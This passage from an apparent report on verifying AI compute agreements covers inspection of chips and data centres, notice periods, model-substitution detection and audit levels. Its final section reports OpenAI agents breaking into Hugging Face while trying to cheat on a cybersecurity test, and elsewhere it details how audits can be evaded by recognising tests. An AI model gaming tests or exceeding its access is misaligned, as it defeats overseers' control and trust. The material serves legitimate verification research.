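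At another site, the inspectors and the developer could divide the job. The inspectors would supply, guard and run the chips, so they could be reasonably confident in the results. The developer would control the surrounding room. The developer's guards would check that nobody left with a storage device and would block cables and radio signals, perhaps with metal shielding around the area. As with Shavit's trusted cluster, little more than a pass or fail result could leave the room.

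The developer then has much less need to certify the chips, because even a chip built to spy would have almost no way to send out the data it collected. This is more practical than asking both sides to verify every transistor. Someone could still bribe a guard, though Baker and colleagues point out that developers already run that risk in their own data centres. To depend less on any one chipmaker, the inspectors could run the same calculation on chips from different suppliers and compare the results, which should expose a backdoor unless the suppliers had coordinated.

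Mutually secured chips would give inspectors reliable computers of their own, but these chips cannot show whether the developer's 100,000 chips have been altered. Learning that still depends on how well examiners can detect tampering.

### A blind trial

The most useful evidence would come from a trial in which one team altered some AI servers and a second team tried to find them among unaltered ones, without knowing how many were altered or how. The first team would need to use recent attacks, including those that leave the AI chip untouched. It would also need to open and repair some servers without tampering with them, so that the second team had to tell maintenance from tampering. A separate trial could test seals in the same way.

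*TroLLoc* (2024), a paper on protecting chips from malicious changes during manufacture, cites *Red Team vs. Blue Team* by Puschner and colleagues. That case study examined how to detect malicious circuits in real chips from four generations of manufacturing technology. A similar trial for AI inspections would also have to cover assembled servers, including their memory, circuit boards and enclosures.

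The trial would also have to be fairly large. If examiners caught all of 30 altered servers, the organisers could be about 95 per cent confident that examiners would detect at least 90 per cent of alterations of that kind. The examiners would have to clear about 300 unaltered servers without a mistake to show, with the same confidence, that they raise false alarms on fewer than one in a hundred. Organisers could borrow those servers from a working data centre if the examination did no damage. Trials of destructive methods would be smaller or much more expensive.

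No blind trial of this kind on current AI servers is known to have been made public. In 2025 Baker and colleagues listed attack tests by outside experts among the work that verification still needed, and suggested an international competition or tests by intelligence agencies. These would take place after the first pilot projects and before the equipment was mass-produced. The organisers would have to decide how much to publish, since a list of the alterations that examiners missed would help a developer cheat. Baker and colleagues lean towards opening some checks to public scrutiny and keeping others secret.

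## Can evidence be removed between notice and arrival?

Inspectors can only test servers that are still in the building when they arrive. Most inspections begin with advance notice, because visiting inspectors need visas, transport and somebody to let them in. A developer with something to hide can respond to that notice by deleting, moving or rebuilding things before the inspectors arrive.

The example developer's 100,000 chips sit in 12,500 servers. Staff can send the same command to every machine at once, so deleting files from all 12,500 takes little longer than deleting them from one. Removing hardware takes longer because somebody has to handle each server. Suppose a two-person crew needs half an hour to disconnect a server and load it onto a truck. Fifty crews working around the clock could remove 100 servers an hour and empty the data centre in just over five days.

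A cheating developer would only have to remove the servers it used for the forbidden run, not empty the whole site. The month-long run in the earlier example used about 3,800 chips, or 475 servers, which the same crews could take away in under five hours. That would leave a gap in the inventory, and inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of finding it with about 60 random checks of serial numbers. Deleting the files leaves no such gap, so a developer would presumably do that first.

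| Evidence | Time needed to remove it | What might give the removal away |
|---|---|---|
| Files and logs | Minutes, or hours if staff also overwrite the drives | Copies or hashes that somebody else already has |
| Firmware settings | Minutes to hours, because servers have to restart | Earlier attestations that the inspectors kept |
| Staff accounts | Minutes to close an account, longer to reassign the person | Payroll, door records and former colleagues |
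| Racks of servers | Hours for a few hundred, days for all 12,500 | Missing serial numbers and departing trucks |
| Power and cooling equipment | Weeks or months | Satellite images and electricity contracts |

These rough estimates for a well-organised developer suggest that cutting the notice from five days to five hours would keep most of the servers in place but do very little to protect the files.

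### Concealment in Iraq and Iran

Baker recounts that Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon before the 1991 Gulf War, despite inspections. After the war, the UN Security Council sent inspectors to find and dismantle what earlier visits had missed. In June 1991, Iraq kept a team out of a barracks near Baghdad for several days, and when the inspectors got in, the equipment they were looking for was gone. Days later, the inspectors tracked the equipment to another site and photographed trucks driving off with large magnets for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme the following month.

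Inspectors took four years to expose Iraq's biological weapons, and they did so through import records and an insider after visits to the sites had failed to reveal them. Iraq denied having made such weapons until 1995, when inspectors confronted it with evidence that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. The official who had run its weapons programmes then defected, and Iraq handed over a large store of documents.

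Iran cleared the entire Lavizan-Shian site in Tehran before IAEA inspectors first visited it in June 2004. The site had housed a physics centre that the IAEA came to suspect of early weapons work. Satellite images showed its buildings standing in August 2003 and gone by March 2004. Iran said it had cleared the land because of a dispute with the city. The inspectors found no nuclear material in the soil, but the demolition had made any such material hard to detect. In 2006 the IAEA found a few particles of enriched uranium on equipment linked to the centre, but these did not settle what had happened there.

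The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) describes a wider clean-up. According to information the agency had received, Iran stopped its main weapons project in late 2003, recorded the work in full, and cleaned or disposed of the equipment and workplaces. Iran denied that the project had existed. Based on documents, foreign intelligence and what Iran confirmed in 2015, the IAEA nevertheless concluded that Iran had an organisation suited to coordinating such work before the end of 2003.

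The assessment gives the most detail about Parchin, a military complex where Iran had reportedly installed a large cylinder in 2000 for testing explosives. The IAEA asked to see the building in February 2012, and its director general and head of safeguards entered it on 20 September 2015, more than three and a half years later. Satellite images taken in between appeared to show workers covering the building and replacing its outer walls and part of its roof. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building, and workers demolished five other structures and scraped the ground over a wide area.

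The visitors did not find the cylinder. The agency reported finding signs of recent renovation but no equipment, in a statement quoted by SIPRI (2016), the Stockholm peace research institute. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives, but environmental samples contained none of the compounds that long storage would have left. New satellite images also supported earlier signs that a large cylindrical object had been at the site in the summer of 2000.

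The samples also held two particles of natural uranium that appeared to be chemically processed. The IAEA considered two particles too few to indicate that nuclear material had been used there. FDD, a Washington advocacy group critical of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, cites a press report in which American officials linked the particles to past weapons work (*Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities*, 2016). FDD (2017) adds that Iranians took the samples themselves. The IAEA says it made sure the samples came from the right place and tracked them afterwards.

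The inspectors could therefore contradict Iran's explanation but could not establish what Iran had done in the building. The IAEA concluded that the work at the site had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify anything there.

### Notice periods in arms treaties

Some treaties limit such delays by setting deadlines. New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty, allowed visits only to declared sites. Inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice of their arrival in the country but named the base only after they had landed, so the host did not know in advance which base to prepare. Once they named the base, the host had an hour to stop weapons covered by the treaty from leaving it.

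The United States once stationed monitors permanently at Russia's mobile missile plant in Votkinsk. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* says that under the treaty, Russia instead had to notify the United States 48 hours before any missile left the plant, so that satellites and other intelligence could follow it. A similar rule could cover AI servers leaving a factory or data centre. But a truck full of servers looks like any other truck from above, so someone would probably have to check the serial numbers when the servers arrived.

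Deadlines only help while the host honours the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recounts that the United States and Russia paused inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. It says Russia later claimed that sanctions and travel restrictions were keeping its inspectors out of the United States, which the State Department denied. In August 2022, Russia temporarily exempted all its facilities from inspection under a clause meant for exceptional cases (Interfax, 2022). It missed a scheduled data exchange in March 2023. An AI agreement with a similar clause would let a developer's government close a data centre to inspectors without formally leaving the agreement.

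Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes that the site need not be a declared one. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the timetable. If the inspectors land as early as the rules permit, the deadlines are as follows.

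| Hours after the host learns the location | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 | Inspectors land in the country |
| 24 | The host must have started recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 48 | Inspectors must have reached the perimeter, where they take over watching the exits |
| 120 | Inspectors must have access to the site |

Much of the delay is time for the two sides to argue about where the perimeter should run, which they can do for up to 72 hours. For most declared sites, the whole process should take no more than 39 hours.

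For a data centre, the first day would matter most. Nobody has to record departing vehicles during those 24 hours, and the fifty crews in the example could move 2,400 servers. Removing hardware then becomes riskier, because inspectors at the exits may examine cargo vehicles. But they are not allowed to search people or private cars leaving the site. That exemption matters more for AI than for bulky chemical equipment, because a drive holding a model's weights fits in a pocket.

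### Managed access

The convention also has to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Under "managed access", the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether particular substances are present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings or rooms instead of seeing them all. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed has nothing to do with the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host may not use these protections to conceal a violation.

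Some of these measures would work well at an AI developer. Staff could cover racks that belong to other customers, and inspectors could choose which servers to examine. Limiting an analysis to checking whether a banned chemical is present resembles the pass-or-fail result from Shavit's trusted cluster. Letting the host log off its computers would be a bad rule to copy, however, because an AI developer's computers hold most of the evidence. An AI agreement would need its own list of what the host may switch off, and a way to check those systems without revealing their contents.

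No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. The rules may partly explain why. The accusing state has to describe the suspected violation and provide the information behind its suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source. The host may then have five days to clean up the site. If the inspectors find nothing, the host appears innocent and the accusing state reckless, even if the host removed the evidence on the first day. A state may also fear that the other side will retaliate with its own challenge.

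The power to demand an inspection might still deter some cheating, but with no inspections on record, nobody can tell how much. It seems unwise for an AI agreement to depend on states accusing one another. Routine visits chosen at random, or the automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose, would not require an accusation.

### Deleted data may leave no trace

The comparison with nuclear inspections is weakest when it comes to traces. Uranium particles cling to surfaces, and samples taken at Parchin in Iran still contained two after years of building work. But apart from ordinary wear, a chip that has trained a forbidden model is the same as one that has been answering customers' questions, and files that staff have overwritten may be impossible to recover.

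An AI developer also loses less by deleting evidence than Iraq or Iran did. Iraq had to keep its magnets to use them, and they were large enough to photograph on a truck. A developer can delete every log and training record in the building and still have the finished model on a drive elsewhere.

Records therefore have to leave the developer's control before it receives notice, either as hashes or as continuous readings. The interval between hashes matters more than the notice period. If the developer submits hashes daily, a surprise inspection leaves it able to alter or delete at most the last day's records undetected. With monthly hashes, it could complete a two-week run and erase the records before the next batch was due. The hashes would also have to cover every chip, because a developer could otherwise leave out a forbidden job.

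A hash cannot restore a deleted file, so the agreement would also need a rule about missing records. Such cases can be hard to resolve. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons and kept few records of doing so. Inspectors then spent years trying to establish whether the weapons were gone, and Iraq could not prove that they were, even where it was telling the truth. AI developers delete a lot of data for innocent reasons, such as saving storage or protecting users' privacy. An agreement could require them to keep certain records for a fixed period, stop all deletion when notice arrives, and treat any earlier gap as a violation. The ban on deletion would resemble New START's one-hour rule, but inspectors could enforce it only if they already knew which records should exist.

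### Hardware that was never at the site

A developer could avoid all these precautions by training the forbidden model in another building. Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem. According to Baker, an older IAEA system designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Those weapons programmes were all discovered or ended before they produced a weapon, but Iraq came close enough that governments strengthened inspections considerably.

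Suppose the example developer bought another 3,800 chips and put them in a secret building. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips from the factory than search for the building. Monitors would have relatively few companies to watch in the chip supply chain. Data centres are harder to watch because several modest ones can now train a model together. Tracking works best if it starts before the chips are sold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million existing chips to remain unaccounted for, and 3,800 would be less than 0.4 per cent of those.

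Customs and bank records might help detect later purchases. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a region's chip imports with the needs of its declared data centres, as inspectors compared Iraq's imports of growth medium with the needs of its hospitals. They also suggest requiring banks to report large or unusual purchases. At $30,000 each, the 3,800 chips would cost $114 million, which a bank ought to notice. But shell companies could disguise the buyer, and customs records would miss chips made inside the country. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent, checks buyers of American military equipment both before and after delivery. The checks after delivery matter because a legitimate first buyer can resell the equipment.

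Building designs provide another check. Before 1992, countries generally had to send the IAEA the design of a nuclear facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. After Iraq, the agency began asking for designs as soon as a country decided to build. Its inspectors can visit during construction, while they can still see behind the walls, and return later to look for changes. For a data centre, the plans would show hidden rooms and the capacity of the power and cooling systems. If a site declared 50,000 chips but had power and cooling for 100,000, inspectors would ask why, though the owner may simply be planning to expand. These checks reveal little about undeclared buildings, such as a converted factory.

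The secret building would also be hard to find from its electricity use. If 10 megawatts can run roughly 10,000 H100s, 3,800 would need about 4 megawatts. Wasil and colleagues think coarse measurements of electricity use may only detect large violations, and a developer could hide the demand next to another heavy user. They are more optimistic about infrared images, because chips give off a lot of heat that is difficult to mask, although an owner might put the building underground or release the heat into a large body of water. Even if the owner hid nothing, though, 4 megawatts is well below the 10 that satellites can reliably detect. Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a supplement to their six main layers of checking.

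Insiders can report a site of any size. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who revealed that Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money shared $83 million after the bank settled in 2016. A government hiding a site could keep the team small and prevent its members from contacting anyone abroad. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, so that employees would not have to come forward on their own. The interviewers would still need to know whom to interview, and the staff of a secret data centre would not be on any list.

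Foreign intelligence agencies may be the most likely to find such a site. Baker notes that the IAEA relies on their voluntary tips to identify suspicious places, and much of its information about Parchin came from member states. An AI inspectorate would probably need the same help. Baker and colleagues warn that outsiders find such intelligence hard to verify, so a government accused based on a rival's secret information could plausibly say that the rival had made it up. Inspectors would then have to visit the building, but the accusation would already have given its owner notice.

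## Are the model and records shown to inspectors the real ones?

Even when the hardware is sound and the files are complete, inspectors still have to establish that the developer uses the model and records it shows them. Car regulators faced the same problem with Volkswagen. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, software in the company's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

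Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests using clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the regulators' notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. These clues were reliable because every test followed the same official procedure.

The cheat came to light because researchers measured emissions on the road. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), at West Virginia University, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on set routes in California. Two of the cars also went through a laboratory test, according to *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, a summary by ICCT, the research group that commissioned the work. On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by 15 to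 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

CAFEE (2019), the university's engine research centre, says the research group hoped to show European legislators that low emissions from diesel cars were feasible. The group was not looking for cheating, and its award was only about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). A road test could show that emissions were too high, but not why. The researchers finished testing in May 2013, but Volkswagen's engineers did not admit the cheat to the Californian regulator until September 2015. The affected cars went back to the 2009 model year, and EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number sold in the United States at about 590,000.

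An AI developer that can recognise an inspection could cheat by sending the inspectors' questions to a different model. Inspectors could check for this by also questioning the model through ordinary customer accounts that the developer cannot link to them. This works only for models available to the public, because outsiders cannot query a model that only the developer's own researchers use.

### Substitution, selection and later changes

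A developer hiding a dangerous ability would show inspectors a weaker or better-behaved model than the one it uses. A company selling access to a model might let auditors test the advertised model but give customers a cheaper one.

Inspectors can also reach the wrong conclusion even if no one swaps a model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for auditing only the most visible or best-behaved of a developer's many models. The omitted models may include previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A finding that the public product is well controlled may be correct, but it will mislead readers who assume it covers the developer's other models.

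Brundage and colleagues call later changes to a model's filters or tools "configuration drift". A company might also rewrite the model's instructions or send some users to another model at certain times of day. Even a small change made for an innocent purpose can make the system easier to misuse.

Brundage and colleagues propose different safeguards for different levels of assurance. In a moderate-assurance audit, auditors would develop statistical signatures to check that the model they examined matches the one in use. At high assurance, automated monitoring would look for changes, and any important change would invalidate the certificate. Inspectors could also ask for a list of all the developer's models and choose which to test, as they do with chips. That list would be harder to check than a chip inventory, because staff can copy or alter a model in minutes and it has no built-in serial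 number.

### What an auditor can learn from answers alone

In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues studied what an auditor can learn if a company may change its model after the audit. They considered models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Their auditor wants to know whether the model approves two groups of people at the same rate, which is called demographic parity.

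The company first declares what type of model it uses. The auditor then asks questions, choosing each in the light of earlier answers, and the company replies with the model's real outputs. Afterwards, the company may switch to any other model of the declared type that gives the same answers to the same questions. (The auditor could repeat the questions, so a change in those answers would expose the switch.) If H is the set of all models of the declared type, h is the model shown and S is the set of questions, the company can choose from

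H(h, S) = {h′ in H : h′(x) = h(x) for every x in S}.

An audit is "manipulation-proof" if the difference in approval rates between two groups changes by less than a chosen amount, whichever model the company picks from those that are of the declared type and match its audit answers. Godinot and colleagues proved that if the declared type is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no method of choosing questions can do better than random sampling, because the answer to one question places no limit on the answers to the others.

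Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, 5,000 from each group. The auditor asks about 500 people in each group and finds equal approval rates. The company could then switch to a model that gives the same 1,000 answers but approves everyone else in one group and rejects everyone else in the other, creating a gap of 90 percentage points. To guarantee a gap of no more than 10 points, the auditor would have to ask about 4,500 people in each group. Random sampling is therefore as good as any other method here, but it offers very little protection.

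Godinot and colleagues extended the proof to models that can fit any set of answers with a limited share of errors. In their experiments on common types of models for tabular data, the models most able to fit arbitrary patterns were the hardest to audit robustly. They measured this ability using Rademacher complexity, which reflects how well a type of model can match random labels.

The theorem describes a worst case, and a lender that switched to the model in the example would ruin its business. But the theorem also assumes that the company answers truthfully during the audit, which favours the auditor, because a dishonest company might use a different model to answer. The study did not cover language models, which are also very flexible and often give different answers to the same question, so an auditor could not expect exact consistency. Godinot and colleagues hope their work will persuade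 regulators to seek more than black-box access. A hash of the weights, for example, would commit the company to one model and not just to the answers it has already given, provided the auditor could check that the hashed weights were the ones in use.

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, consider a company that gives auditors different answers from those it gives users. They suggest that auditors use what they already know about the task. In an audit of a social media filter, for example, the auditor might have a set of posts that any reasonable filter should allow. A company that alters its answers to look fair will probably get some of these wrong. If it makes more errors than an honest company plausibly would, the auditor concludes that it has manipulated the audit.

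The auditor has to keep private what answers it expects, because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a company that knows this can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. Even when the auditor's data is private, a company can hide some unfairness by changing only a few answers, and their simulated audits measured how much it could hide before being detected. This method would be harder to use on advanced AI, because inspectors may not know what answers to expect from a new model.

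### Identifying a model by its answers

Auditors have an easier task if they only need to check whether a service runs the model it claims to run. Some commercial services already substitute a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8 per cent of the services tested failed an identity check. One that claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared to be running GLM-4-9B, a different company's model.

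Zhang and colleagues' method, IRIS, asks a model for random numbers or short random strings. Language models are poor at producing randomness, and each is biased in its own way, such as towards certain digits. The auditor first collects answers from a trusted copy of the claimed model and from possible substitutes, then checks which of these the suspect service's answers resemble.

A service might send only some requests to a cheaper model. Suppose it sends 30 per cent of them, and half of that model's answers reveal the substitution. Each question then has a 15 per cent chance of revealing it, and 15 questions together have a 91 per cent chance. But the genuine model sometimes gives suspicious answers too, so IRIS used 80 questions in its main commercial test to keep false accusations rare.

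Such comparisons can wrongly reject an honest provider that has changed the settings but not the model. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in coding agents, which are AI systems that read, edit and run programs. Several earlier methods, including IRIS, rejected every honest service that had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. Asking more questions makes this worse, because it gives the auditor stronger evidence of a permitted difference.

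CertClaim therefore starts with a list of permitted settings. The auditor gives the service coding tasks and separate test questions, and rejects its claim only if no single permitted setting explains all the results. In 18 combinations of claimed models, software and tasks, CertClaim always kept false accusations within the statistical limit that Lu and colleagues had set. IRIS did so in seven. (Lu and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and IRIS was not designed for coding agents.)

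A third approach, SUMMARK, needs the provider's help. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how a trusted auditor prepares each model before it enters service. The auditor trains a small add-on that makes the model slightly favour a secret set of words when it summarises its reasoning for the user. The auditor can later check a summary for the right pattern without access to the provider's computers.

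| | IRIS | CertClaim | SUMMARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the main tests | 17 commercial and open models | 44 models, eight of them as claimed identities | Four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights |
| Evidence for one check | 80 answers | Six coding sessions and separate test questions | One summary |
| Substitutions detected | 85% on average, with 30% of requests diverted | 97% on average | 97.5% to 100% on average, depending on the subject |
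| False accusations | 1.7% | 1% | 1% |
| Main failures | Closely related models; honest changes of settings | Blends of the claimed model and a close relative | Rewritten or forged summaries |

These detection rates come from different tests, so they do not show which method is best. The figure for IRIS also leaves out 54 of the 272 model pairs, mostly close relatives, because they were too hard to tell apart. This could matter a great deal to an inspector, because a developer could hide a dangerous version of a model by showing a closely related safe one. CertClaim separated unrelated models perfectly but had trouble with blends. Its token-rank probe checks the words a service produces against the claimed weights. For one claimed model, the probe caught at most 8.3 per cent of the blends containing a quarter or less of an older version.

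High sensitivity causes problems too. IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers running the same open model, because they differed in numerical precision and low-level software. Inspectors would have to decide in advance which differences count as a different model.

A provider that recognises the test can still cheat, much as Volkswagen did. When Lu and colleagues simulated a provider that used the genuine model to answer half of CertClaim's token-rank questions, the detection rate for a compressed version of one model fell to 15 per cent. They also trained a simple classifier on ten leaked audits. It identified at least 99.6 per cent of later audits that used invented coding tasks, but no more than 1.1 per cent of those that used real problems from the same projects as ordinary customers' requests.

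SUMMARK's average detection fell to 79 per cent after a bilingual rewrite of the summaries. In the worst case, a forger who had trained a substitute model on genuine summaries fooled the test 63 per cent of the time. SUMMARK also checks only the summary, so a provider could use the claimed model to write the summary and another model to write the answer.

All three methods mainly address commercial services whose providers want to save money. None has been shown to work against a government willing to build a special system to deceive inspectors. All three also need a trusted sample of the claimed model. For models whose weights are private, CertClaim gets this sample from the developer's own service, so it can help catch a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest developer. Inspectors could instead record the model's answers during a visit and later compare them with answers from the public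 service. A match would suggest that the developer had shown them the model its customers use, but inspectors would learn nothing from it about models that have no customers.

### Checking training records

Inspectors can also use training records to check a model. They can repeat parts of the training, as they would on Shavit's trusted cluster, provided the developer has already handed over hashes of the records.

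Suppose a developer saves 1,001 copies of a model's weights during training, dividing the run into 1,000 segments. The check would work as follows.

1. The developer sends the inspectors a hash of each copy as soon as it exists, along with hashes of the training data and settings for each segment.
2. After the run, the inspectors choose some segments at random.
3. The developer supplies the weights from the start and end of each chosen segment, and the data and settings used in between.
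4. The inspectors check that these match the earlier hashes.
5. They repeat the training from the starting weights and compare the result with the recorded end.

If 50 of the 1,000 segments are false, inspectors who check 45 have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. But those 45 segments are 4.5 per cent of the training, and for a run of 10²⁵ operations, repeating them would take 100 H100s about 52 days at full speed.

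If the developer saved ten times as many copies, each segment would be a tenth as long. Inspectors could check 45 segments in only about five days, with the same chance of catching a run in which 5 per cent of the segments were false. But at one terabyte per copy, the developer would have to store about 10,000 terabytes instead of 1,000. The hashes take up almost no space.

Random checks are less likely to catch a developer that falsifies very little. It might keep genuine records for a while, then swap in another model's weights and continue training. Only one segment in 1,000 would be false, and 45 random checks would have a 4.5 per cent chance of including it. Inspectors should therefore also repeat any segments in which the weights changed by an unusually large amount.

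Comparing the results is hard because computers round numbers as they work, so the order of addition can change a total. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant figures can get two different answers when it adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds back to 1.00 after each addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. AI chips divide large sums into many parts and may combine them in a different order each time. The resulting small differences can grow over thousands of training steps.

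An honest rerun of a training segment may produce slightly different weights, and even the smallest difference gives a completely different hash. Inspectors can use hashes to confirm that they received the original files, but they have to compare the rerun's weights with the recorded ones directly and allow some margin. Repeating the segment several times would help them see how much honest runs vary.

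If inspectors allow a margin of 0.2 per cent, the developer might make a smaller false change in every segment, always in the same direction, until the changes add up to a large one. But too narrow a margin causes false accusations. The exactly repeatable calculations that would prevent hidden messages in a model's answers would also help here, but both sides would need to run them in the same fixed order on compatible chips and software, which might slow training.

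A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the developer submitted the hash, but not that the records describe the developer's main model. If the developer passed off a small, harmless model as its most powerful system, all the files would match and every training segment would pass, because the developer really did train that model.

Inspectors need Shavit's logs or the hashes from a network tap to link the records to the developer's chips. They also need compute accounting to find out whether records are missing. Genuine records of a run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations would account for only about 4 per cent of what the example developer's declared chips could do in a month at half speed, so the inspectors would ask what those chips did the rest of the time.

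### Certificates for the model in use

A certificate could let users check that the model serving them is the one auditors tested. The auditor would hash the model's weights and settings, then sign a certificate containing the hash, the test results and an expiry date. Whenever the developer started the service, a trusted execution environment would hash the files it loaded, and the hardware would sign the result. A user's software could compare this hash with the one in the certificate and refuse to send anything if they differed.

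Unlike a statistical test, this comparison would catch even a very small change to the weights, but it would also reject harmless changes. A compressed copy of a model has a different hash, and so does a set of instructions with one corrected spelling mistake. The certificate would therefore need to list permitted versions, as CertClaim does for settings, and the changes that require a new audit.

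On current servers, such a certificate would rely on attestation by both the CPU, typically from Intel or AMD, and the Nvidia AI chip. Someone who extracted an attestation key, as researchers did in the TEE.fail attack, could present a valid certificate while running a different model.

Brundage and colleagues include hardware attestation in their highest level of assurance. In January 2026 they thought this level might be possible by late 2027 if large investments began soon. Lu and colleagues point out that users cannot set up such protection without the provider's cooperation. A regulator could make that cooperation a condition of offering the service.

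A certificate also covers only the machines that present it. A developer could run the certified model on most of its servers and something else on the rest. Customers would notice a missing certificate if their software checked for one, but a model used only inside the company has no customers. Inspectors would need a report from all 12,500 of the example developer's servers, including supposedly idle ones, and would have to visit any that failed to report.

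## What access auditors and regulators have in 2026

Outside evaluators have so far had much less access than a report from every server would give them. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field for *Frontier AI Auditing* and found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators still had only black-box access, often through the same service as ordinary customers. A few, mainly government institutes, had also seen material such as internal documents and a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). Evaluators could very rarely examine a model's weights or the values it computes internally.

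Developers usually agreed the terms of assessments in confidential contracts, and could influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what anyone published. Each assessment also covered only the version tested, and companies often updated their systems without letting the evaluators look again.

### Four levels of assurance

The four grades of audit mentioned at the start of this report, which Brundage and colleagues call AI Assurance Levels, describe what better audits would require.

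| Level | What auditors receive | What they could detect | What they could miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; chain of thought; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed models; any intentional concealment | Achievable, with early pilots completed |
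| 2. Moderate | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of training logs; records of how the company allocated its chips; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in anything not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Full access to all models and training data; computing records with cryptographic proof of origin; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment or chips; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
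| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident logs throughout; several independent audit teams; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

The example developer's claim to have trained no model with more than 10²⁵ operations would need an audit at the third level. An auditor could say that the computing records ruled out an undisclosed run above an agreed size only at that level. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at lower levels will probably have to take claims about computing power on trust. An auditor at the first level might conclude that three weeks of testing had found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

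The higher audit levels are harder because the company has to open everything to outsiders, and because some of the technology for checking its records does not exist yet. The third level also requires somebody other than the audited company to pay the auditors. Money is probably not the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that a second-level audit might cost $1 million or more and that the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year, whereas the example developer's chips cost $3 billion at $30,000 each.

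Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The group includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and could gain work from the proposal. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless make modest claims about what evaluators had achieved, and count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits to reach even the lowest level.

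### Six days at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, obtained deeper access in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each developer a private report and published its findings after the developers approved which non-public information it could disclose. The arrangement covered models that customers could not query, but METR apparently still relied on each developer to identify its most capable model.

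In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

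The three investigators had far more material than they could read. According to METR's report of 26 August, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. If each investigator had read one message a minute for eight hours a day, together they would have read about 8,600 in six days, or 12 per cent. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they acknowledged in the report had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

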